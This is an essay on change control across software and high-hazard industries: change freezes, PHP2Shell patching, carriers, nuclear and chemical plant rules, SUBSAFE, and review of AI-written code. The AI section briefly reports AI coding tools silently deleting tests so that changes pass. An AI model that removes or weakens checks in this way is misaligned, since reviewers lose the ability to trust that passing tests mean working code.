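A change freeze is the strictest form of waiting. If an outage during a holiday sale costs ten times as much as one in a normal week, delaying a faulty change until after the sale prevents most of the loss.

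However, a freeze mostly delays faults rather than removing them. Suppose the team that finishes ten changes a week normally releases them together each Friday. At the FCA's average fault rate, a release of ten changes has a 15% chance of containing a fault. If the team skips two Fridays and keeps working, the next release contains 30 changes, and the chance rises to 38%. The expected number of faults over the three weeks is the same, but when something fails, the engineers have to consider 30 changes instead of ten, and 435 pairs of changes that might interact instead of 45.

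The changes may also be out of date by the time they run. An engineer who tested an update before the freeze has since started other work, much like the OANDA developers who had to fix old software for the banks. A freeze can also cause problems before it begins if people rush to meet the deadline.

The team can avoid much of this by releasing the backlog in small groups instead of all at once. If it temporarily releases 20 changes a week while finishing 10 new ones a week, it clears a backlog of 20 in two weeks. It can also freeze only the risky changes, as Meta does. A company needs a way to release urgent repairs even when it holds back new features.

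### When the change is a repair

In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, made the need for such an exception obvious. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collected the early warnings and advice. PHP's developers scheduled the fixes for 14:00 UTC on Wednesday, October 21, but word of the flaws had already leaked, and Amazon later found an attempted attack from October 17.

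OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that a security firm's decoy servers received the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. A second kind of attack began at 16:21 UTC on October 21, less than two and a half hours after the scheduled release. The decoys recorded attempts but couldn't show whether an attack would have worked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity on ordinary servers also began soon after the patches came out. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw by comparing the old and new code.

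A company whose change board meets on Tuesdays would have discussed the patch on October 27, six days after its release. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the afternoon of October 26, researchers in Delft had counted more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. Another researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers that he had deliberately made easy to attack. On October 28, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaw to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network linked to the US government.

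Many companies that waited were probably lucky, since the flaws were hard to exploit. SC Media UK found no mass exploitation in the first five days. On October 22, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack, despite millions of attempts. Reacting also took Japan's banks offline. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

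A company deciding on October 21 knew none of this, but the break-even rule favours speed even if the danger seemed modest. About 1.5% of the emergency changes in the FCA review caused a new incident. At that rate, if a bad patch costs $50,000, a day of testing that catches every fault saves an average of $750. If a break-in would cost $5 million and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening that day, the delay costs an average of $5,000. The losses and the daily chance of a break-in are illustrative, but with these losses, waiting a day pays only if the chance of a break-in that day is below about one in 6,700.

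Temporary protection can make a short delay in patching safer. Tsai's collection includes settings that administrators could apply within minutes to turn off one PHP feature or block certain uploads. The person who proposed these settings recommended them for only a few hours, and a PHP developer warned that "the only mitigation is patching".

WordPress, a popular program for running websites, had removed much of the waiting in a similar emergency three months earlier. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) describes how WordPress released a fix for a critical flaw on July 17 and turned on forced automatic updates for affected versions. Site owners didn't have to notice the warning or call a meeting, but they also couldn't test the fix first, and a faulty update could have broken many sites at once.

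Companies that had postponed ordinary upgrades were in the worst position. The official PHP fixes covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, although the flaws went back to version 5.4, and Arghire reported that many servers ran outdated versions. OffSeq listed source-code fixes for the older versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. Anyone on a still older version faced years of accumulated changes in a single upgrade, during an attack. The FCA found a similar pattern at financial firms. Those with less old technology made a smaller share of their changes as emergencies, and their emergency changes succeeded more often.

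## How high-reliability organizations control change

Organizations that run chemical plants or submarines put much more work into judging a change before they make it than software teams do, because an explosion or a sinking can't be reversed. Software engineers can usually restore the old version when a release fails. Some of the organizations that run these higher-risk systems have excellent safety records.

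A group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying these organizations in the mid-1980s. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that the group chose the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California. The researchers asked how organizations that could easily have had disasters had avoided them, rather than starting from disasters.

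### Who may stop the work

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that officers on aircraft carriers planned the next day's flights by arguing and bargaining, despite the steep formal hierarchy of rank. They turned to a superior only when they deadlocked, which was rare. Events on the flight deck could move too fast to consult anyone, and even the lowest-ranking sailor there had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing certain dangers. Superiors might criticize the decision later, but they did not punish the sailor for being wrong.

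In 1991, La Porte and Paula Consolini reported a similar shift among air traffic controllers. When traffic grew heavy, colleagues gathered around a busy controller to watch for trouble. Roberts summarizes the pattern by saying that routine decisions follow rank, while urgent ones move to whoever knows most.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out a limit to this freedom: a junior sailor may abort a landing but may not order a risky one. Aborting is nearly always safe because the sky around a carrier is fairly empty, but at busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A software company could copy the Navy's rule by letting anyone pause a rollout but not letting anyone start one alone. It would first need to make sure that a half-finished rollout is safe.

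Carriers also rely on overlapping checks. The arresting gear, which catches landing aircraft with cables, has four engines that the crew must set for each plane's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people listen in on the settings, and sailors in two places repeat them. By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had handled 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew recalled six or seven serious errors in the whole fleet over 20 years, and Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate at about one in a million.

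Independent checks could produce such a low rate. If one person makes a mistake in one setting out of 1,000, and an independent checker misses one mistake in 1,000, only one setting in a million stays wrong. But if the checker misses a tenth of the mistakes, perhaps because both people read the same faulty display, the rate rises to about one in 10,000. The Navy has separate teams set the four engines by hand in different compartments. Two managers who approve a software change after reading the same summary are much less independent.

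Most of this research is about operating a ship rather than changing it. Rochlin and colleagues found that the Navy generally changed a practice only after some unit had demonstrated and documented an improvement at sea. Carriers returning from a refit also went through something like a staged rollout, in which the crew spent weeks handling single aircraft and many more weeks gradually increasing the number. When the Navy shortened one ship's training period by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

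Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two organizational researchers, later condensed findings like these into five principles. Organizations should treat small failures as warnings, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to expertise over rank. An explanation published by Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, quotes a hospital doctor's version of the first principle: "to constantly entertain the thought that we have missed something". The principles describe an attitude more than a procedure, so a company can't use them to decide who should approve a driver upgrade.

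### Strict checking at Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon is the Berkeley case most useful for studying change control, because its engineers were constantly repairing and modifying the plant. *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) describes six months of fieldwork there that began in 1989.

Radiation protection staff could halt refuelling immediately if they saw a dangerous practice. Each reactor earned about $100,000 an hour when running, so a halt could be expensive. Another 36 people inspected critical maintenance jobs, and a separate group could review any activity that might affect safety. These groups reported to four different levels of management, some of them 200 miles away in San Francisco, which made it hard for any one manager to hide bad news.

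The plant employed about 125 people in such roles, more than a tenth of its workforce. At an estimated $100,000 each, they cost $12.5 million a year, or roughly five days' revenue from one reactor. A plant with so much to lose from a shutdown can afford many more checks than a small software company.

The plant shortened its refuelling shutdowns despite the checking. Staff met the managers' goal of cutting one shutdown from about 90 days to almost 70. The next had a target of 62 days and took 58. This is good evidence that strict control can coexist with fast work, although the plant had unusual advantages. Engineers could usually get money for a technical improvement, and inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had an office on site. The NRC was likely to impose harsher penalties for problems it found before the plant reported them.

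The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant had more than 4,500 written procedures, and the number was growing by about 10% a year. Staff wrote procedures in ever finer detail while suspecting that each one might contain a flaw. La Porte and Thomas thought this suspicion might keep the plant from becoming too rigid.

*Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) describes two plants where workers had to follow procedures word for word, although everyone knew the procedures were incomplete. A plant therefore had to allow some leeway or have a quick way to correct the text. During shutdowns, one of the plants placed as many engineers as foremen in the foremen's offices, so a crew that found an error had an engineer nearby.

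Maintenance crews at both plants also needed permission from a shift supervisor in operations before they touched any equipment. The crews resented this outside approval, but the supervisor knew which cooling systems the reactor needed at that moment, and the crew might not. One plant settled disputes between maintenance and operations through a planning centre of almost 100 people, while the other had 37 planners and left the departments to bargain directly. Bourrier's comparison suggests that high-reliability organizations can organize approval in more than one way.

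### The Flixborough bypass

The standard example of an unassessed change comes from a chemical works at Flixborough, England. The plant processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid used in making nylon, in a row of six large reactors. In March 1974, staff found a long crack in the fifth reactor. They removed that reactor and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe to keep production going.

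The reactors had 28-inch openings, but the widest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Each reactor also stood lower than the one before it, so the pipe needed two bends. Workers attached both ends to flexible bellows and rested the pipe on scaffolding.

A court of inquiry reported in 1975 that staff had checked whether the pipe could carry the flow and whether a straight pipe would withstand the pressure. Nobody had calculated how the pressure would push on a bent pipe held between two bellows. The only drawing was a full-size chalk sketch on the workshop floor. The post of works engineer was vacant, and nobody on site had the expertise to recognize the problem.

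On June 1, after two months in use, the pipe gave way. The escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. Engineers have since disagreed about the exact sequence of the failure, but not about the missing design check.

The bypass had worked for two months, so a short trial would probably have made it look safe. A director's signature would have helped only if the director had asked for the missing calculation. The plant needed a qualified mechanical engineer to review the design, and a rule requiring that review even for temporary repairs.

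### Management of change in chemical plants

US law has required such a review since 1992, when OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*. The regulation, 29 CFR 1910.119, aims to prevent or limit catastrophic releases of dangerous chemicals (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*). Its paragraph (l) covers management of change.

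It applies to changes in chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to changes in buildings or other facilities that affect the process. As DOE's *Management of Change* (2004), a handbook from the US Department of Energy, sets out, the company must have a written procedure that deals with certain points before any change:

1. The technical basis for the change.
2. Its effect on safety and health.
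3. Any revisions that the operating procedures need.
4. How long the change will last.
5. Who must authorize it.

A parallel Environmental Protection Agency rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Management of change*, lists the same five points. According to J. J. Keller's *Management of change*, the company must then tell affected workers about the change and train them before it starts the altered equipment. It must also update its safety information and operating procedures. HSE Blog explains that, in practice, companies set levels of authorization according to risk and do a final safety review before start-up.

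The first point would have required the calculation that was missing at Flixborough. Under the fourth, calling a change temporary does not exempt it. The fifth lets the company choose who approves a change. None of the five points requires a committee or a distant manager, so a plant could comply by letting a qualified engineer who works beside the crew decide.

The main exemption is for a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as one that satisfies the design specification. If a pump fails, the plant can install another that meets the same specification without a new assessment. Replacing a reactor with a pipe plainly doesn't qualify, but less obvious cases depend on how complete the specification is. If the specification gives a gasket's size but not its material, a new gasket may meet it and still dissolve in the chemical the gasket is supposed to contain.

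### When a nuclear plant may change itself

Nuclear operators can make many changes without asking the NRC first. Under the regulation that allows this, 10 CFR 50.59, the operator screens each proposed change by comparing it with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses the accidents it must withstand.

According to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the operator needs an amendment to its licence if the change alters the technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the plant runs. It also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

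- Cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident already analysed.
- Cause a similar increase in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in important safety equipment.
- Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result.
- Exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material.
- Replace a method of analysis that the safety report relies on.

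Suppose a plant wants a new cooling pump that takes 12 seconds to start, while the safety report assumes 10. Engineers would have to redo the analysis of accidents in which the pump matters. If the extra two seconds make almost no difference and the change passes the other tests, the plant can install the pump. If the reactor would get significantly hotter and an accident could release more radiation, the plant must apply to the NRC and wait for approval.

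An operator that decides a change doesn't need approval must keep a written evaluation explaining why. NRC (2001) also requires a summary report of these changes at least every 24 months, and NRC (2021) guides staff who review the evaluations. The regulator therefore examines many changes after the operator has made them.

This system became less strict in 1999. The older rule required prior approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question" (Federal Register, 1999). Read literally, that covered any possible increase in the chance of an analysed accident, however small. The "minimal increase" test lets the NRC focus on more important changes. Under a newer rule, in CustomsMobile's *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports*, the test is whether a change would make a sequence of events significant to risk when it previously was not.

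The weak point of 50.59 is that operators judge their own changes. San Onofre, another Californian plant, installed new steam generators around 2010 after its owner concluded under the rule that it could change the design without prior approval. In January 2012, a tube in one of them leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in many other tubes. The plant never restarted. NRC review beforehand might not have prevented this, because the supplier's computer model had underestimated how fast steam would flow past the tubes. But the case shows that a screening test can fail when the analysis behind it is wrong.

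### SUBSAFE and the submarine hull

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, gives operators less freedom. The Navy created it after the submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst and let in seawater.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the submarine *Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new method, and only where testing wouldn't delay the work. About 14% of those were substandard. If the rest were similar, *Thresher* went to sea with more than 400 bad joints.

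SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep the sea out and those that let the submarine surface if water gets in. For each part inside this boundary, the Navy requires what it calls objective quality evidence, such as a test result or a record of the metal used, and does not accept an experienced engineer's confidence in its place. Once the Navy has certified a submarine, anyone who works inside the boundary must follow a process called re-entry control. They record why they are opening the system, what they do, which tests they run afterwards and who takes responsibility.

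The Navy also divides authority over these decisions. A programme manager controls cost and schedule but can choose only among options that an independent technical authority has accepted. A separate safety organization checks that everyone has followed the rules. The technical authority is an outside approver as DORA's surveys define the term, but it has to understand the engineering and can't trade safety for an earlier sailing date.

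### Do these rules prevent accidents?

SUBSAFE has the strongest record. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then, it has lost only *Scorpion*, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

The comparison overstates SUBSAFE's benefit, because losses were already falling. Only three of the 16 submarines sank after 1945. One had a battery explosion and another collided with a ship, neither of which SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. Submarines also improved in many other ways after 1963. The 400 suspect joints on *Thresher* are better evidence for the programme, because they show that the Navy was sending out boats with serious hidden faults and had a test that could find them.

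Naval reactors have a good record too. Paradies (2025), in *High-Reliability Organization Misconceptions*, counts more than 60 years without a major reactor accident. He served on two nuclear-powered cruisers and now sells safety training, so he is not neutral, but he is frank about the drawbacks, recalling working days of 12 to 18 hours, burnout and failed marriages. He also says that general workplace safety on the same ships was only average. The submarine *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain, killing one sailor, despite the Navy's care over its hull and reactor.

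The case for management of change and 50.59 rests mainly on accidents like Flixborough, in which a proper assessment would probably have found the fault. Such cases show what an assessment can prevent, but not how often real assessments succeed. No study appears to have isolated the effect of either rule. OSHA's regulation applies only to plants that hold more than a set quantity of a hazardous chemical, so researchers could compare plants just above and just below the threshold. But the comparison might be misleading, because some companies keep their stocks low to avoid the rule.

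### The critics and the replies

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to stop it. Adding safety equipment can make this worse. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) retells the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Safety improvements therefore need the same assessment as any other change.

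Dulac and colleagues accept much of this argument but reject Perrow's pessimism, because engineers can make a system simpler or separate its parts. Air traffic control does this by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. Staged rollout and isolated clusters serve a similar purpose in software.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, collected near misses involving American nuclear weapons. Leveson and colleagues observe that, since no weapon has ever detonated by accident, this history could mean either that the safeguards are robust or that the country has been lucky. A record of zero disasters can't show which is true if even a poorly run organization would probably have had none.

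The Berkeley research has a related problem, because the group picked organizations with good records and then described their habits. To learn whether those habits prevent accidents, researchers would need to know how many organizations had the same habits and failed. Roberts concedes that most work in the field still relies on cases chosen this way. Bourrier found that a French nuclear plant with an impressive safety record lacked several of the supposed hallmarks of high reliability. Managers there only tacitly acknowledged workers' skills, and the plant's groups had little shared training or culture. La Porte and Thomas are careful to present Diablo Canyon as a challenge to theories about regulated companies rather than as a typical plant.

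Some critics doubt that high-reliability organizations have good safety records. Roberts once proposed that an organization is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that a hazardous operation could fail at any second, so a site with an accident every day would still meet this definition because it avoided failure in the other 86,399 seconds. They say that aircraft carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities. Paradies also would not count carrier flight decks as highly reliable.

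Roberts answers with Rochlin's stricter list of criteria. Among other things, an organization must maintain both safety and performance to be allowed to continue, and it can't easily trade one for the other. These criteria clarify the label but don't improve the carriers' accident figures. It seems more accurate to describe a particular task as reliable than to describe a whole organization that way, because the Navy may set arresting gear almost perfectly and still lose aircraft in other ways.

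The most serious objection for anyone who runs computer systems is that these organizations use stable technology. Leveson and colleagues note that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, largely because nobody could introduce new technology safely. This lack of change risked gridlock in the skies. Aircraft carriers were also slow to adopt improvements such as the angled deck. The Berkeley researchers themselves wrote that staff in these organizations knew almost everything technical about what they were doing. Few people could know a training cluster that well when its drivers, firmware and network software change all year.

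Rochlin and colleagues describe carriers differently. After 1946, crews had to learn to handle jets, angled decks and new landing systems, mostly at sea and without manuals. Almost the entire crew also changed every 40 months or so. This is reasonable evidence that reliability doesn't depend on a stable team. But it doesn't fully answer Leveson, because the Navy spread those technical changes over many years. It is weaker evidence that an organization can absorb a new technology every month.

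Leveson and colleagues also argue that safety is easy to put first when little competes with it. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its flights in bad weather, but a company has customers and deadlines. Diablo Canyon is a partial counterexample, since its staff could and did stop work that cost $100,000 an hour to delay. However, they were overseen by a regulator that could have shut the plant down for longer.

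### Where software practice differs

High-reliability industries and software companies agree more about change control than their differences suggest. The nuclear rule requires outside approval only for changes that fail a screening test. *Accelerate* did not link similar selective approval to slower delivery. Chemical plants can choose their own approvers. Both traditions favour reviewers who understand the system and can respond quickly, and neither gives much support to a weekly meeting of managers who know little about the change.

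Nuclear operators can rely less on trials than software teams, which can try a change on a canary and roll it back. Operators can't cause a reactor accident to check whether a new pump starts in time, so they have to rely on calculation, tests of individual parts and independent review. This is why Rochlin's criteria include a reluctance to learn by trial and error when a single error could be catastrophic.

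Expert review saves more when an organization can't first test a change on a small scale. Suppose a change has a 2% chance of a fault that would cost $10 million if it affected the whole system, and an expert reviewer would catch half of such faults. Without a trial, the review saves an average of $100,000 per change. If a canary exposes only 1% of the system to the change and always reveals the fault, each fault costs $100,000 and the review saves an average of $1,000 per change, a hundredth as much.

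Batch size is another difference. A nuclear plant saves up hundreds of repairs and modifications for one refuelling shutdown, because stopping the reactor is expensive. DORA's findings imply that such a large batch would be risky. The plants manage the risk with planners who work on the schedule all year, supervisors who control access to equipment, and tests before restart. A software company that copied the large batches but didn't pay for similar planning would be exposed to that risk.

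Trials have limits in software too, because a canary catches only faults that appear quickly, on a small scale and in something the team measures. The Flixborough bypass would have passed a month-long trial with normal readings. A software change that slowly corrupts stored data, or fails only when every machine runs it at once, could also pass a canary. For such changes, the chemical industry's question about the technical basis is worth asking even at a company that can roll back almost everything else.

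## Peer review when AI writes the code

In most software teams, a peer reviewer asks about a change's technical basis. Results from the early DevOps surveys were more favorable to peer review than to approval boards, but people wrote nearly all code then, slowly enough for other people to keep up.

AI now writes most of the code at some leading AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Reviewers at such a company face far more code than before, and the AI may make different mistakes than a human colleague would.

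### What colleagues find and what they miss

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied how programmers at Microsoft reviewed each other's work. They interviewed programmers, surveyed about 1,000 programmers and managers, and classified 570 review comments. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect, and most of those were small slips in logic. Reviewers more often suggested ways to make the code cleaner. They also learned how the system worked, which helps when something breaks and the author is away. The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding what a change did and why.

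As with approval boards, a low catch rate doesn't mean that review prevents few failures, since catching one serious bug in a month may justify many comments about naming.

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) estimated how many extra defects appeared after release in poorly reviewed components of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Components had up to two extra defects when many changes skipped review, and up to five when reviewers participated little, for example by approving changes in a hurry or without discussion. The study was observational, so some of these components may have been worse for other reasons. Still, it suggests that a company gains little from requiring a review of every change if nobody has time to do it properly.

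Reviewing AI-written code is harder in some ways than reviewing a person's. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) describes developers checking code that "looks remarkably similar to correct code". A confused colleague often writes confusing code, which alerts the reviewer, but a model can write wrong code as neatly as correct code. A reviewer can also ask a colleague who wrote the code why a line is there, but one who only prompted a model and glanced at the result may have no better answer than the reviewer's own guess.

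Tests can mislead the reviewer too. In the foreword to DORA's 2025 publication, Gene Kim, who co-wrote *Accelerate*, lists silently deleted tests among the problems he has seen with AI coding. When a change passes every test, the reviewer still needs to check whether it removed or weakened any tests.

### The arithmetic of reviewer time

Before AI wrote much code, review took up a small part of a programmer's week. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reported that the median developer at Google spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing about four changes. That is roughly 40 minutes per change, and a typical change altered only a couple of dozen lines.

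Anthropic now merges too many code changes to keep working this way. It merged an average of about 2,500 a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September. The technology writer Jennifer Riggins quotes these figures from Anthropic's blog in an interview, *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026). The table applies Google's 40 minutes to those numbers. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that a company has 1,000 engineers who each review for two hours a day.

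| Month in 2026 | Changes merged per day | Review hours needed per day | Full-time reviewers needed | Minutes available per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 2,500 | 1,667 | 208 | 48 |
| September | 30,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 4 |

In May, this imaginary company could have reviewed every change at the old pace. By September, its reviewers would have only four minutes per change. McIntosh and colleagues counted a review as hasty if the reviewer read more than 200 lines an hour. At that limit, a reviewer can read about 13 lines in four minutes. The company would have to hire thousands of reviewers, let people approve changes they had barely read, or stop requiring a person to review every change.

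This calculation is rough, because the changes at Anthropic may be smaller than Google's were and many may be routine edits that need little thought. But even at ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours a day, two and a half times what the company's 1,000 engineers could give.

Delays grow well before reviewers run out of hours. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time a change spends waiting and under review is

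1 / (capacity − arrivals).

Suppose a team can review 100 changes a day. If 80 arrive each day, a change takes an average of 1/20 of a day to get through review. If 96 arrive, it takes 1/4 of a day. Volume has risen by 20%, but changes take five times as long because they tend to arrive in bursts and the team has little spare capacity to catch up.

Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports a similar pattern. In the company's 2026 data, AI use is associated with 16% more merged pull requests (proposed changes that are ready for review) per developer and a 441% increase in the median time pull requests spend in review. Pull requests were also 51% larger, so longer reading may account for part of the delay. Incidents per pull request rose by 243%. These figures come from Faros's own records of its customers' work, although the title has led some people to credit them to DORA.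 Those customers may not be typical, and Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams and spotting such problems.

Other evidence also supports the existence of a bottleneck but is less informative about its size. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, in which teams described pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability.

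InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify went beyond code review and changed its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back changes after AI more than doubled the number it merged each month. In his talk *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, likewise urges managers to get past bottlenecks such as code review.

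### DORA on AI, speed and stability

If more changes and hastier reviews cause more failures, failures should rise as teams adopt AI. DORA's survey (2024) reported that AI adoption improved individual productivity and job satisfaction but worsened software delivery. It estimated that for every 25% increase in AI adoption, throughput (how many changes reach production, and how quickly) fell by 1.5% and instability rose by 7.2%.

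Laura Tacho of DX said AI adds risk "not because of garbage code" but because changes get larger (InfoQ, 2024). This fits the argument about batch size, except that Tacho means the size of a single change rather than the number released together. Large changes are harder to review and repair. DORA drew a similar lesson and recommended small batches and thorough testing. But the survey doesn't show that the size of changes caused the slowdown or instability it found.

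Nearly 5,000 people answered DORA's 2025 survey in June and July. AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, a reversal of the previous year's result, but it was still associated with more instability. DORA measured instability by the change failure rate and the rework rate, which is the share of deployments that were unplanned fixes for bugs affecting users.

The 2025 survey also measured differences between good teams more precisely than the 2019 survey, which had a wide lowest band for change failure rate. In 2025, DORA offered seven bands, starting with 0 to 2%, and 36% of respondents reported a rate below 8%.

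AI adoption was also associated with better code quality, which seems to conflict with greater instability. Each change may have been slightly better, but teams may have released more changes than their tests and reviews could handle. Respondents may also have overrated the code. DORA's adoption score combined how much they relied on AI, how often they turned to it and how much they trusted its output, and someone who trusts AI will probably also think well of the code it writes. DORA cites an experiment by METR, a research group, in which developers believed AI had made them 20% more efficient when it had actually slowed them down by 19%. The tools in that experiment were much weaker than today's, but it shows how far people can misjudge their own work.

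The same bias makes the result on instability more believable, since AI enthusiasts had little reason to exaggerate the problem. The result doesn't prove that AI caused the instability, because companies under pressure to release quickly may have adopted AI faster and also cut corners elsewhere.

DORA found no evidence that AI adoption weakened the link between instability and harms such as burnout and poor product performance. It was testing some people's argument that instability matters less when AI can repair faults quickly.

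The benefit seems to depend heavily on the surrounding system. DORA recounts a trial at Adidas in which teams that could independently test and release their work reported productivity gains of 20 to 30%. Teams whose work was tightly coupled to the company's central business software saw little or no benefit. A training cluster may be more like that central software, because one driver affects every job.

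In 2026, DORA published guidance on costs rather than another survey of results. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the time that developers spend checking AI's work a "verification tax" and the cost of extra failures an "instability tax". It includes a sample calculation in which a company goes from 50 deployments a year to 56, while its change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Each failure takes four hours to fix, and each hour of downtime costs $100,000:

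- Before AI: 50 × 5% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000 a year.
- With AI: 56 × 6% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000 a year.

The company in DORA's example loses an extra $344,000 a year to downtime, as InfoQ (2026) also reports. Had the failure rate stayed at 5%, the extra deployments would have added only $120,000. The rise from 5% to 6% is an assumption made for the example, not DORA's estimate of AI's effect. The company also saves $11 million worth of developers' time, far more than the added downtime costs. A company whose failures can destroy a month of training would need very different numbers.

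DORA also reasons that developers must gain more time from AI than they lose to instability, because its survey linked AI use more strongly to individual effectiveness than to instability. This doesn't follow, since the survey measured effectiveness and instability on different scales, neither of them in hours.

DORA treats the instability as a temporary effect of learning to use AI. Harvey told TechTarget in 2025 that it was no surprise that throughput improved first, because stability tends to come second when people are under pressure to move faster. That may be right, but instability appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 surveys. DORA won't have new survey data to check this, because it announced in September 2026 that it would not run a survey that year (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*). The 2025 survey is already out of date in one important respect, because 61% of respondents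 said they never used AI agents that work largely unsupervised, and companies now use such agents to produce thousands of changes.

### Two episodes at Amazon

Amazon used peer review after outages in 2025 and 2026 that the press linked to AI, but it is hard for outsiders to learn whether the review helped.

In December 2025, customers in one of the 39 regions of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows their spending. The Financial Times blamed AI. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong access rights, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or manual action. It said that the interruption affected no other service and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. It also denied a claim that a second event had affected AWS.

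Afterwards, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production. The company didn't give details, but reviewing access is different from reviewing code. An access reviewer would check whether an engineer, or a tool acting for one, needs permission to change a live system. Catching one role with too many permissions could prevent many bad changes, including commands run directly in production, which a code reviewer might never see.

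Amazon's argument that AI wasn't the cause is reasonable but incomplete. People misconfigured access long before AI, but the consequences of excessive access depend on who or what uses it. An agent can run many commands in the time it takes a person to read one, so there may be less chance to notice a mistake before it does damage.

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported on a series of outages affecting Amazon's retail website and app, as relayed in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had written to staff that the site's availability had "not been good recently". An internal briefing linked a trend of incidents with a large blast radius to AI-assisted changes. It also said good practice and safeguards for some new uses of AI weren't fully established. As a result, junior and mid-level engineers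 would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes.

Amazon disputed most of this. It said the outages had happened over about a week and were unrelated to each other, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

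Press reports described a separate 90-day rule that required two people to review changes to about 335 critical systems. Amazon's denial doesn't clearly cover this rule. As described, it applied to every change to those systems, not specifically to engineers who use AI, even if worries about AI helped prompt it. Both the reports and the denial could therefore be accurate.

The reported rule is also better designed than the one Amazon denied. A company can usually identify its critical systems, but it can't easily tell which changes are AI-assisted once almost everyone uses AI. A rule based on AI use also gives people a reason to hide it. And requiring senior engineers to approve everything would quickly use up their time. Suppose a senior engineer reviews three changes a week from each of four junior engineers. At 40 minutes per change, that takes eight hours. If AI triples the juniors' output,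 it takes 24 hours, more than half the working week.

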